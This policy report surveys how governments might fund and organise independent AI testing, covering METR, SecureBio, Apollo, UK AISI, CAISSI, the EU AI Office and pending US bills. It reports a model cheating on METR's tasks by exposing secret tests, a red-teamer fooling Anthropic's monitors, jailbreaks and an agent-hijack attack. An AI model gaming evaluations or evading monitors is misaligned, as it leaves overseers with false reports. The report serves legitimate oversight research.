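# Government support for independent AI testing: ways to fund and organise third-party red teaming and evaluation

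## What outside testing of AI is and who pays for it now

Companies that build artificial intelligence test their own models before release and publish some of what they find. In outside testing, somebody else does this work: a research group, a consulting firm, a university laboratory or a government unit. This matters because the developer earns money from the model and so has a stake in the result, and people outside the company can rarely check that result for themselves. The need has become pressing with frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems, which a small number of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train at great expense. Governments in the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, Singapore and elsewhere want more outside testing of these models, but few people can do it and there is no settled way to pay them.

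### The terms

An evaluation is a structured test of what an AI system can do (such as answer hard virology questions), what it tends to do (such as take a tempting shortcut in a coding task), or what someone can make it do. Red teaming is testing in which people or programs act as adversaries, looking for failures and ways around safeguards. In the first half of 2026, a researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, worked inside Anthropic for some weeks and played the part of a misbehaving AI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, although monitors that could also read the researcher's notes would have caught the attempt almost immediately.

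An audit compares a company's claims and practices with a stated standard. Auditors may run evaluations, but they may also read records, interview staff and check whether the company followed its own release procedure. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes verification from evaluation within an audit. Verification confirms a particular claim, such as how much computing power a training run used, while evaluation measures the properties of a system or of the organisation behind it. Standards for auditing AI are still new. When the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) asked for public comment, people disagreed about whether independent audits were possible before the criteria had been agreed. Some warned of "audit-washing", in which a weak audit makes a company look sounder than it is (NTIA, *AI System Evaluations*, 2024).

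Assurance covers all the work of producing evidence that lets others rely on claims about an AI system. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance, from the lowest, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them, to the highest, where they can rule out material deception by the company. They place the best practice of early 2026 at the lowest level and consider the top two not yet feasible. Accreditation, by contrast, is formal recognition that a laboratory or firm is competent to do a specified kind of test.

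People in the field also classify tests by who carries them out. In first-party testing, the developer tests its own model. In second-party testing, a customer does, as when a bank tries out a chatbot before buying it. A third-party tester is neither the developer nor its customer. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) argues that third-party testing could reduce conflicts of interest and bring in a wider range of expertise. A firm still counts as a third party if the developer pays it to test the model, which is why much of the debate about independence is about who pays.

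### One test from start to finish

In June 2026 METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had not yet released. The arrangement is a useful example because METR (2026) described it in unusual detail.

METR began by signing a standard non-disclosure agreement with OpenAI. Because OpenAI was going to share sensitive information, its legal and communications staff had to review and approve whatever METR wanted to publish.

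OpenAI then let METR query the final checkpoint (the saved version of the model that the company meant to release) through a programming interface. METR could also query a "railfree" version, which lacked both the external filters and the trained habit of refusing dangerous requests. When a model refuses, testers learn little about what it could do for someone who had broken its safeguards. OpenAI also let METR see the model's raw chain of thought (the text it writes while working towards an answer) and updated the company's answers to a METR questionnaire about risk.

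METR tested the model on a suite of software tasks, and it knows roughly how long each task takes a skilled person. It plots the model's success rate against that time to find the task length at which the rate falls to one half, which it calls the model's "50% time horizon". A model with a ten-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a skilled person ten hours.

METR ran the tasks in a harness, a program that lets a model take actions such as running code and see the results. Grading was difficult because GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on that harness. In one task it hid code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the secret tests METR would use to grade the work, and in another it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR usually counts a cheating attempt as a failure, which gave a horizon of about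 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the cheating attempts gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours). Counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours, well beyond the range the tasks can measure reliably.

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement, but it still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not meet the "Critical" threshold for self-improvement in OpenAI's safety policy. It based that judgement largely on the long-run trend in AI capabilities and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied from its own tests.

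OpenAI then reviewed METR's draft, on an informal understanding that it would look only for confidential material. METR says it did not change any conclusions or the tone as a result. But OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion that depended on non-public information, and METR told readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight. METR published on 26 June, the day OpenAI released the model to a limited group of trusted organisations.

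A second outside team, SecureBio, tested the same model before release. Its *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* covers biological misuse, which METR's post did not. With OpenAI's biological content filters switched off, SecureBio gave the model four sets of knowledge questions and three sets of multi-step laboratory and software tasks. Its virologists and molecular biologists then questioned the railfree version by hand. OpenAI advised on getting the best performance from the model, but SecureBio kept control of the method. The model outscored every human expert on all four knowledge sets. The railfree version usually found a known, though inconvenient, way to get a genetic sequence past a commercial DNA-screening tool, a task that the launch version refused. After the limited release, SecureBio also tested the safeguards and found that the model refused 66% of high-risk prompts, while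 the best models refuse more than 90%.

Other tests follow roughly the same steps on different terms. METR (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic released in September 2026, under an unpaid agreement with ten business days of access and five tasks. METR drafted a summary, which Anthropic could review and edit. METR then approved the final wording, and the text appeared in Anthropic's system card, the document a developer publishes alongside a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes the external testing as consistent with the company's finding that the model was far from replacing Anthropic's own researchers. That is accurate, but a reader could easily take "consistent with" to mean "confirmed by", and METR had stated that it was not trying to verify compliance with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Publication can also lag. METR's observations on Claude Mythos 5.2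 date from 23 September, and METR (2026) published them on 9 November.

Each contract sets its own terms for publication, and these vary more than any other terms. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study covering Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies had no right to approve the text, but any of them could have quietly withdrawn before agreeing to the use of its private information. For METR's later *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove anything non-public, and METR could tell readers that it had done so. The report opens with a notice that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Apollo Research, which studies whether models covertly work against their developers, signed an agreement with OpenAI in November 2026 to place six people inside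 the company for four months. Under the terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence but not a finding that is merely unfavourable.

### Who does the testing, and on whose money

Specialist research organisations do much of the best-known outside testing of unreleased models. METR concentrates on loss of control over AI agents, SecureBio on biology, and Apollo on covert misbehaviour. According to its *Governance* page, Transluce is an independent non-profit that founded and chairs the AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers that issued a standard for independent evaluations in December 2025.

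Commercial firms are the second large group. The defence and technology contractor Booz Allen evaluates AI systems for clients, according to Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026). Anthropic has taken on the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator alongside METR and SecureBio, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI has signed up Goodfire, which analyses the internal workings of models. University groups mainly contribute methods and public benchmarks, such as Stanford's HELM, which compares many models on common tests. Academics seldom need a developer's permission for this work because they can use publicly available models, but this also means they usually test models after release.

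National testing bodies make up the rest. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) have both tested models before release, and Brundage and colleagues credit them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed. An international network of such bodies, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, has ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a best-practice document issued in July 2026, the network called third-party evaluators crucial to the trusted adoption of advanced AI (NAAIMES, 2026). State bodies also have to ration their effort, and the work UK AISI lists from its network partners includes French advice on what to test first when time, computing power, access and expertise are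 all short.

Money for outside testing comes from philanthropy, developers' fees, government grants and contracts, and state budgets, which fund national bodies. METR is the clearest example of philanthropic funding. It says it relies on donations from foundations, wealthy individuals and pooled charitable funds. It refuses money from AI companies and bars gifts from employees of frontier developers. But it also has other kinds of support. It lists UK AISI among its supporters, earns a small part of its income from a contract with the European AI Office, and receives large amounts of free model use from AI companies. METR would otherwise have to find money for that use, so its financial independence from the companies extends only to cash. METR's founder explains in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it must also compete with the developers for staff, which makes the work expensive for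 a charity.

Fees are harder to see because most of the contracts are private. In the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), more than a hundred signatories ask that no developer own or govern its evaluators, that the two have no other significant business together, and that no payment depend on the findings. The testers' own rules would therefore allow a flat fee for the test. Anthropic similarly states that evaluators should hold no equity in the company and should not depend on it financially. Neither text gives a figure for how large a fee can be before it amounts to dependence.

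Philanthropy has filled the funding gap so far. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls it unpredictable and too small to support a field that has to grow. Donors also choose which risks to fund. They have paid for testing for loss of control and biological weapons, but may not pay to test for less dramatic risks.

### Why a market may supply too little

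One might ask why anybody needs donors or governments here, when companies buy financial audits and laboratory tests every day.

A published test result is close to what economists call a public good, because anyone can use it without leaving less for others. Suppose a test costs $2 million and is worth $20 to each of a million people whom the model will affect. Together they gain $20 million, but none of them would pay for the test alone, and each can wait for someone else to pay. The developer will buy some testing, since a tester may find a fault before customers do. But it will stop once further testing no longer benefits it, well before the public stops benefiting, and it has no particular reason to publish the results. Competition makes the problem worse. Brundage and colleagues point out that if only some companies submit to audits, the careful ones bear a cost that their rivals avoid,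 while the public stays exposed to the weakest firms in the industry.

More money would not be enough by itself, because nobody outside the company can examine an unreleased model without its consent, which usually comes with conditions on timing, scope and publication. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, argues that testers who hope for future access have a reason to be lenient, and also objects to the ties that donors and staff create between testers and the AI industry. The public, which wants the inspection, cannot turn to another owner of the same model the way a dissatisfied buyer in most markets can turn to another inspector.

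Buyers also struggle to judge the quality of tests. METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11 hours, 71 hours and more than 270, came from the same runs of the same tasks and differed only in how METR treated cheating. A hospital manager or member of parliament who saw just one of them could not tell that another defensible rule would have changed it more than twentyfold. The Center for Democracy and Technology notes that it remains very difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend. When buyers cannot tell careful work from careless work, the careless work sells because it costs less, which economists call adverse selection. Brundage and colleagues apply the idea to developers, among whom a cautious company pays for real safety while a less cautious one makes the same claims for less, but it applies equally well to testers. They recommend an accreditation programme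 for frontier auditors, the usual remedy in other industries.

The best reply to all this, from the same paper, is that insurers and large customers may create the demand by themselves. Insurers find frontier AI hard to cover because the risks are new, possibly catastrophic and poorly described, and some have begun to exclude harms from AI altogether. An audit would give them data for setting a price. A developer that wanted cover would then have to buy an audit, and the businesses that build on its model might have to as well. Large customers that cannot examine a model themselves, such as banks or government agencies, would rather rely on one shared audit than repeat the work, so audited developers would win contracts and their rivals would seek audits too. An audit might also help a company show in court that it had taken reasonable care.

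A commercial market for evaluations already exists, but Eric Syphard, who heads AI at Booz Allen, complained to Curi that many evaluations take a "performance-only view" and leave out things like how often a model creates software vulnerabilities. This is unsurprising, because customers pay to learn whether a product will work for them, and insurers care about losses their policies cover. Neither has much reason to pay for studies of harm to strangers beyond the limits of any policy, or of what a model does inside the developer's own offices before it has customers. Insurers can also keep excluding AI from their policies, which is cheaper than commissioning tests. Brundage and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they ask governments to settle insurers' pending requests about exclusions and to write audits into public procurement. The private demand they describe would still need a government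 to start it.

### A short timeline

- 2023: The United Kingdom founds its AI Safety Institute, the first national testing body for frontier models, and the United States announces one of its own. Both later change their names, the British one to the AI Security Institute.
- March 2024: NTIA recommends that the US government require audits of designated high-risk AI systems and support "a vigorous ecosystem of independent evaluation".
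- November 2024: Governments set up the international network of institutes.
- July 2025: The Trump administration's AI Action Plan calls for an AI evaluations ecosystem. Support for the idea has now outlived a change of president, though the plan sets it within a programme for speeding up American AI.
- June 2026: METR and SecureBio test GPT-5.6 Sol before its release.
- September 2026: OpenAI discloses six new incidents involving its models. METR has by then investigated an earlier one that involved Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the point that tests of a final checkpoint could not have caught that incident, because it arose much earlier in development. Leaders of frontier companies promise outside evaluators access like that of employees, a commitment that Apollo Research's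 *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes with the warning that too little access or money could empty it of meaning.
- October 2026: Anthropic starts to give a METR team such access. It has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledge to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The pressure for legal duties grows at the same time: News From The States' *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits.
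- November 2026: OpenAI signs agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of testers and judges that the terms fall short of the access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September.

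## The view that governments should test AI models themselves

Most of the outside testers described so far need a developer's permission to test its models. The developer can decline the next contract, shorten the testers' access or cut a paragraph from their report, and a charity like METR cannot stop it. Supporters of state testing want a public body to test models with its own staff, and many also want a law requiring companies to give it access.

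### The case for a state tester

Taxes, not clients, pay for government testers, so they lose no income when they report that a model is unsafe, and the developer cannot respond to a bad result by hiring a more agreeable firm. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Representative Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, said, "No industry gets to police itself." She complained that AI companies write their own rules while their models break out of test environments and hack other firms. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), California Senator Adam Schiff draws a lesson from social media, where Congress left companies to regulate themselves. He wants independent monitors inside AI companies, and he wants a law because a voluntary scheme reaches only the firms that volunteer.

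Governments also have information that private testers may not lawfully see. A tester has to know the right answer to judge whether a model's answer about a warhead is dangerous, and in the United States much of that knowledge is secret. In 2025 Anthropic worked around this problem with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which looks after the American nuclear arsenal. The agency wrote a list of warning signs that it could share with Anthropic's staff, and that the company could not have written itself. Anthropic used the list to build a filter that separates worrying conversations about nuclear technology from harmless ones. Cyberattacks raise a similar problem, because intelligence agencies know more than any research group about which weaknesses hostile states are exploiting.

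Finally, only a state can penalise a company for refusing to be tested. It can demand access to a model, fine a company that withholds it and stop a release. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which campaigns against the building of superintelligent AI, argues in *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* that without a duty to disclose, a government cannot be confident it knows what companies have built until they release it. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, calls hacking the strongest ground for early testing, because the public gains nothing from learning about a model's dangerous cyber abilities after launch. A state that learns of them earlier can also warn banks and power companies.

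A government testing body does not gain these advantages all at once. Public funding immediately frees it from relying on payment from the companies it tests, but it can use secret knowledge only if the agencies that hold it share it, and only a legislature can give it legal power. The British and American testing bodies both still depend on companies' consent.

### The UK AI Security Institute

UK AISI grew out of a task force that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023. It is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator. Its researchers study whether models could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or carry out cyberattacks, whether models might escape human control, and how well developers' safeguards hold up. They also built Inspect, a free program for running evaluations that other testers can use. In February 2025 the government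 replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name and put more weight on crime and national security.

In mid-2026 the institute had almost six times the funding and more than three times the staff of its American counterpart, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which defends British networks. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI, and its interim director came from GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency. Through these links, its results can reach people with the authority to act, which the institute itself lacks.

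The institute gets models before release because companies agree to hand them over. Several leading developers agreed in principle to government testing at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, and the institute has since worked out the terms with each of them. OpenAI described one such collaboration in September 2025. The institute had begun attacking the company's safeguards against biological misuse that May, first for the ChatGPT agent (a version that operates a computer for its user) and then for GPT-5. OpenAI supplied unreleased versions of the safeguards, a model variant that did not refuse requests, and the reasoning of the models that monitor for dangerous requests. The testers reported the weaknesses they found, OpenAI changed the system, and the testers tried again. They sent more than a dozen detailed reports, some of which led to engineering fixes and others to changes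 in how OpenAI enforced its policies.

This is more thorough than testing a finished model because the testers could see why an attack failed and adjust the next one. For example, a safety monitor's reasoning shows an attacker which phrase raised suspicion. An ordinary user would need far longer to find the same vulnerability, and a tester with a week of ordinary access might report that there was none.

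Developers have credited the institute with finding vulnerabilities in their models. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 records several jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its training to refuse) that UK AISI discovered. OpenAI's output monitor caught most of what these jailbreaks produced, but one got past every layer of protection, and OpenAI said it was patching it. In 2026, Transformer found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for its Mythos and Fable models both listed multiple vulnerabilities that the institute had discovered, but none that the American centre had.

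A company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product, so these credits are good evidence that state testers find faults the developers had missed. They are weaker evidence about how safe the models are, because the developer writes the card and chooses how much of a finding to publish. Most of the credited findings also concern safeguards against misuse, which a company can patch within days. A finding that a model deceives its overseers would be harder to fix and more embarrassing to publish.

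### CAISSI and its agreements with developers

The American body began as the US AI Safety Institute, which the Biden administration established in 2023, according to American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. The Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and it is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement laboratory within the Department of Commerce that helps industries agree on voluntary standards.

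Under the mandate set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the centre is industry's main contact in the US government for testing. It is to sign voluntary agreements with developers and evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that may threaten national security. It should concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. It also assesses foreign models, including whether they contain backdoors, and develops test methods with the Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments and the intelligence agencies.

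Parts of this mandate fit awkwardly with the case for a state tester. Access to classified knowledge is one of the main reasons for having such a body, yet the centre leads only the unclassified work and relies on other agencies for the classified work. The mandate's examples of risk omit loss of control over AI systems, the subject of much of METR's work. The centre must also protect American technology from "burdensome" foreign regulation and help to secure American dominance of international standards. These duties give it an interest in the success of the companies it tests, even though no company pays it.

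On 5 May 2026, the centre announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those it already had with Anthropic and OpenAI. The new agreements allow it to evaluate models before and after release and to do joint research. Carvao reports that the centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. The work includes red teaming, data sharing and attempts to bypass a model's safety systems.

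In 2025 the centre's staff also found two serious security flaws in the ChatGPT agent. Combined with a trick for hijacking the AI, the flaws would have let an attacker take over the computer session the agent was using and pose as the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of the report. The centre's absence from the 2026 system cards therefore does not show that it lacks skill. Transformer credits it with some of the strongest technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work on OpenAI's language models.

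The centre needs no agreement to test models whose weights anyone can download. When the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in June 2026, the American testers could run it on their own machines and try whatever they liked. They can't do this with American firms' closed models, which are generally more capable.

The ability of Anthropic's Mythos model to find thousands of software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider a government review of models before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS. Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, spoke of releasing models only "after they've been proven safe". The order that followed in June set up a voluntary scheme instead.

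Yet in the same month, on 12 June, the government issued an export-control directive that cut off non-US citizens' access to Mythos and Fable. It also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. Transformer reports that the testing centre had apparently examined Anthropic's model days before the directive, but that its results seem to have had little influence. Political advisers and cabinet members fought over the decision. The United States has shown that it can stop a model, but its testers do not control that power, and the people who control it do not have to consult them. In April the White House had also removed the centre's new head after four days, and in June it stopped the centre from publishing its assessments.

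### The EU AI Office and the other national bodies

In the European Union, the AI Act gives the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, the legal power to test general-purpose models. The office can first demand documents from a model's provider. If these are not enough to show whether the provider is complying, the office may evaluate the model itself. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, in particular after a warning from its panel of scientific experts. The provider then has to give access, through a programming interface or by other technical means, and the Commission can ask for source code. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also order a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

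These enforcement powers, which the British and American governments lack, began to apply in August 2026. CSIS finds that the European rules cover more models and more kinds of harm than any American state law, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights. A company can still release a model in Europe without waiting for the AI Office to test it, and the office steps in when it has a reason to. The office can hire some of the expertise it needs, since the Act lets it appoint independent experts, and METR already has a contract with it.

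China also reviews AI services before the public can use them. Carvao compares the American agreements with China's 2023 rules, which require many public-facing services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator. The Chinese reviews serve political censorship as well as safety, which suggests that legal power over releases does not by itself produce the kind of testing that supporters of a state tester want.

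Other countries have smaller bodies, and most sit inside an existing research or government organisation.

| Country | Body and start | Where it sits | Character of its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, February 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Publishes guides to evaluation and red teaming |
| Singapore | AI Safety Institute, May 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research and joint tests, including tests in several languages |
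| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Research and evaluation, with a basis in the country's AI law |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute, November 2024 | Federal industry department | Research, partly through universities and the National Research Council |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute, announced January 2025 | A hub that works with universities and other partners | Research on risks and tools suited to Indian conditions |
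| Australia | AI Safety Institute, announced November 2025 | Federal industry department | Technical advice to government and regulators |

The companies that train the most capable models are American, so testers in these countries have less to bargain with and gain more from sharing methods. All but India belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which the UK coordinates and which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. In joint exercises, several members have run the same tests on the same models in different languages, compared the scores and looked for the causes of any differences. One exercise in 2025 tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cybersecurity weaknesses. The network can make one country's results more useful to another, but it has no power to obtain models.

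### Proposals to give testing legal force

Members of the US Congress have tried to make government testing mandatory rather than leave it to developers' consent. In 2024 a group of senators introduced a bill, *To establish the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office*, which would have placed the new office in the Department of Commerce. In 2025 the Republican Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers of the most advanced systems to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme before release or face fines of at least $1 million a day. MIRI called the bill "a great first step" but objected that it would not require disclosure before training began or before a company used a model internally.

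Interest grew quickly in September 2026. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing for a vote on their AI bill. Other Senate negotiators were drafting a bill that would let Washington block unsafe models and would override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

The SAFE AI Act goes furthest towards testing by the state. Jacobs drafted it with Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, and Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, who announced the text in a release carried by Targeted News Service on 2 December. It is a discussion draft, which the sponsors can still revise before they introduce it. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes how it would work. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test each model before the company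 released it or used it internally. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

The rule on internal use addresses MIRI's complaint about the earlier bill. The draft also allows CAISSI to make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" and keep a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that the centre could in effect forbid fully automated AI research. This would greatly expand the centre's authority, since it currently has no power to compel companies.

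Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act a day later, on 3 December, according to the release carried by Targeted News Service. It would create a licensing system in which no advanced model could go on sale without approval. The government would decide whether to approve a model, but independent verification organisations, private bodies that assess developers, would run the tests. Hashim and colleagues point out that the SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three main bills under which the government would test models directly. The third, Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act, also relies on private verifiers. Schiff's bill would keep the legal powers of a government regulator but lose much of what government testing could add, unless the private bodies obtained security clearances and some protection from the companies' influence.

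Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar division in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He proposes a law based on risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on how fast AI systems can improve themselves, slower development of the most advanced models, and embedded evaluators, who are testers working inside a company with access like an employee's. The government could block risky training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build the technology first.

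The plan depends more on state power than on state testers. Anthropic had already published a framework for legislation, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, under which developers would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator. The company's own embedded evaluators so far include a team from METR. The SAFE AI Act comes much closer to having the state do the testing.

### The charge of regulatory capture

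Regulatory capture occurs when an industry bends the rules, or the regulator, to its own advantage. David Sacks, who advises President Trump, applied the term to Amodei's November plan, Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, described a "chilly reception" for the proposals outside Anthropic. The suspicion predates the plan. OpenAI called for the licensing of powerful models in 2023, and in an earlier essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei acknowledged that people had long accused Anthropic of capture.

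The argument is that a company with tens of billions of dollars in revenue can afford to host government evaluators in its offices and wait before each release, while either requirement could put a smaller rival out of business. A leading firm also has less to lose from a general slowdown. So when leading firms ask for rules, they may be using safety as an excuse to protect their position.

Critics gained firmer evidence in October 2026, when *Politico* published a leaked draft of a federal bill that Anthropic had been passing to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that the draft might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it already was. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's proposed AI safety bill only kicks in if 50 deaths*, the draft would apply only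 to dangers of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and would in effect leave the Commerce Department as the only agency able to stop a model. Weak rules can also serve an industry if they take the place of stronger ones.

Supporters of state testing can answer the worry about small rivals by saying that most American proposals apply only to developers above a high threshold of computing power, spending or revenue. A start-up that adapts someone else's model would seldom come near it. But the threshold would have to rise as computing gets cheaper, or the law would gradually cover companies that nobody now considers frontier developers.

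The leaked draft is stronger evidence against letting companies write the terms than against government testers. Anthropic's June framework asked for a federal law to displace state law on frontier safety, and it proposed evaluators hired by developers. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place, and the SAFE AI Act has public employees do the evaluations instead. If Anthropic had captured the process, the bills would probably look more like its own draft. Capture may be a greater danger under the voluntary arrangements already in force, where even a government tester needs the company's goodwill to get access to its next model.

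### Too slow, or too weak

Daniel Castro of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, warned after the May agreements that innovation might "move at the speed of Washington, not Silicon Valley". Arvind Krishna, IBM's chief executive, accepted the idea of reviews but wanted each to take "a few days or a few weeks", and feared a bloated bureaucracy. People who favour regulation share some of this worry. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the slow, tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings*.

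The tests themselves need not take long. METR had ten business days with Claude Opus 5.5, and a state body that already knew the company's systems could work at a similar speed. Delay is more likely to come from agreeing on definitions, settling disputes between departments, and deciding what to do with a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), for example, notes that four years after Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents, the government still had no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

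Carvao suggests that Congress could limit the danger by naming a narrow class of models and risks, setting time limits for each review, giving companies a right of appeal and protecting their trade secrets. With a time limit, however, some models may go untested if the testers can't keep up. The Institute for Security and Technology examined a proposal for compulsory evaluation by the American centre in which a developer could release its model if the centre missed the deadline. If five developers each released six models a year and the centre could finish one evaluation a month, it would test 12 of the 30, and the other 18 would be released legally without testing. Without the deadline, the same shortage of staff would hold up those 18 launches, and companies would blame the government for the delays.

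The opposite complaint is that state testers do too little to matter. Transformer observes that nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI. The events of June 2026 showed how easily officials could decide without it. The usual proposal is to give the centre more money and establish it in law. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, wants a budget of at least $84 million a year and direct access to senior officials. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* describes a draft bill that would write the centre into statute, with a director appointed by the Commerce Secretary. That would make the centre harder to abolish, but its director would answer to a politician. The bill would not give the centre a veto either, since IAPP's *A bipartisan blockbuster bill on AI* notes that the draft relies on private audits after training.

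Some lawmakers have considered moving the centre from the Commerce Department to the Department of Energy, War or State, because Commerce's duty to promote growth may conflict with caution. The Department of Energy has supercomputers and the nuclear laboratories, so testers there would be closer to the secret knowledge that supporters of government testing value. But moving the centre would not change the law, and a more secretive department would probably publish less.

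Britain's experience suggests that a tester can be useful without legal power. UK AISI cannot compel companies to cooperate, yet they give it unreleased models to test, fix problems it finds and credit it publicly. Skilled staff, steady funding and a government that listens seem to explain much of this. But so far companies have had reasons to cooperate, and the problems have mostly been cheap to fix. Nobody has yet seen how a company responds when the institute asks it to give up a profitable release.

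The American bills would settle that question in law, but it would take time. The SAFE AI Act would almost immediately give the Commerce Secretary emergency powers to halt a model, but most of its other measures would start only after 18 months. Even if Congress had passed the draft on the day it appeared, government evaluators would probably not have started work before June 2028. In the meantime, the administration seems to expect private testers to do much of the work, even though the government has its own testing centre. Hashim and colleagues report that the Super Intelligence Force, a White House task force, has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors.

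## The view that governments should fund outside testers

A government can have AI models tested without employing the testers. It can pay a university to invent a test, hire a non-profit to run one, or supply the data and computers that testers need. In *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues (2025) observe that much of the expertise needed to build evaluations is in the private sector. They also worry that a national testing body could become a "single point of failure" if it lost funding. Several outside testers could continue without it and check one another's results. Public money also makes testers less dependent on the companies whose models they examine, though it makes them dependent on ministers.

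### The American recommendations of 2024

NTIA's *Earned Trust through AI System Assurance* (March 2024) shaped much of the current form of this view. The agency noted that the federal government already had some of the resources auditors and red teamers need, and could share them. It asked Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute and to establish the National AI Research Resource, a public stock of computing power and data for researchers. Evaluators would get test datasets, cloud computing, access to parts of AI systems and support for independent red teaming. NTIA also wanted the government to hire people who could run and review evaluations, and to pay for training.

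NTIA saw this spending as preparation for compulsory testing. It wanted regulators to require independent evaluations of high-risk systems, but conceded that there might not yet be enough capable auditors to cover them all, so some requirements might have to start late. But it also expected a legal requirement to make the auditing industry mature faster, so it did not want to wait until the auditors were ready.

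Anthropic made a similar case that year. *Third-party testing as a key ingredient of AI policy* called for more public money for testing and evaluation. *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* asked governments to fund NIST's work on common red teaming standards, and to fund independent public bodies and non-profits that would red team models with developers.

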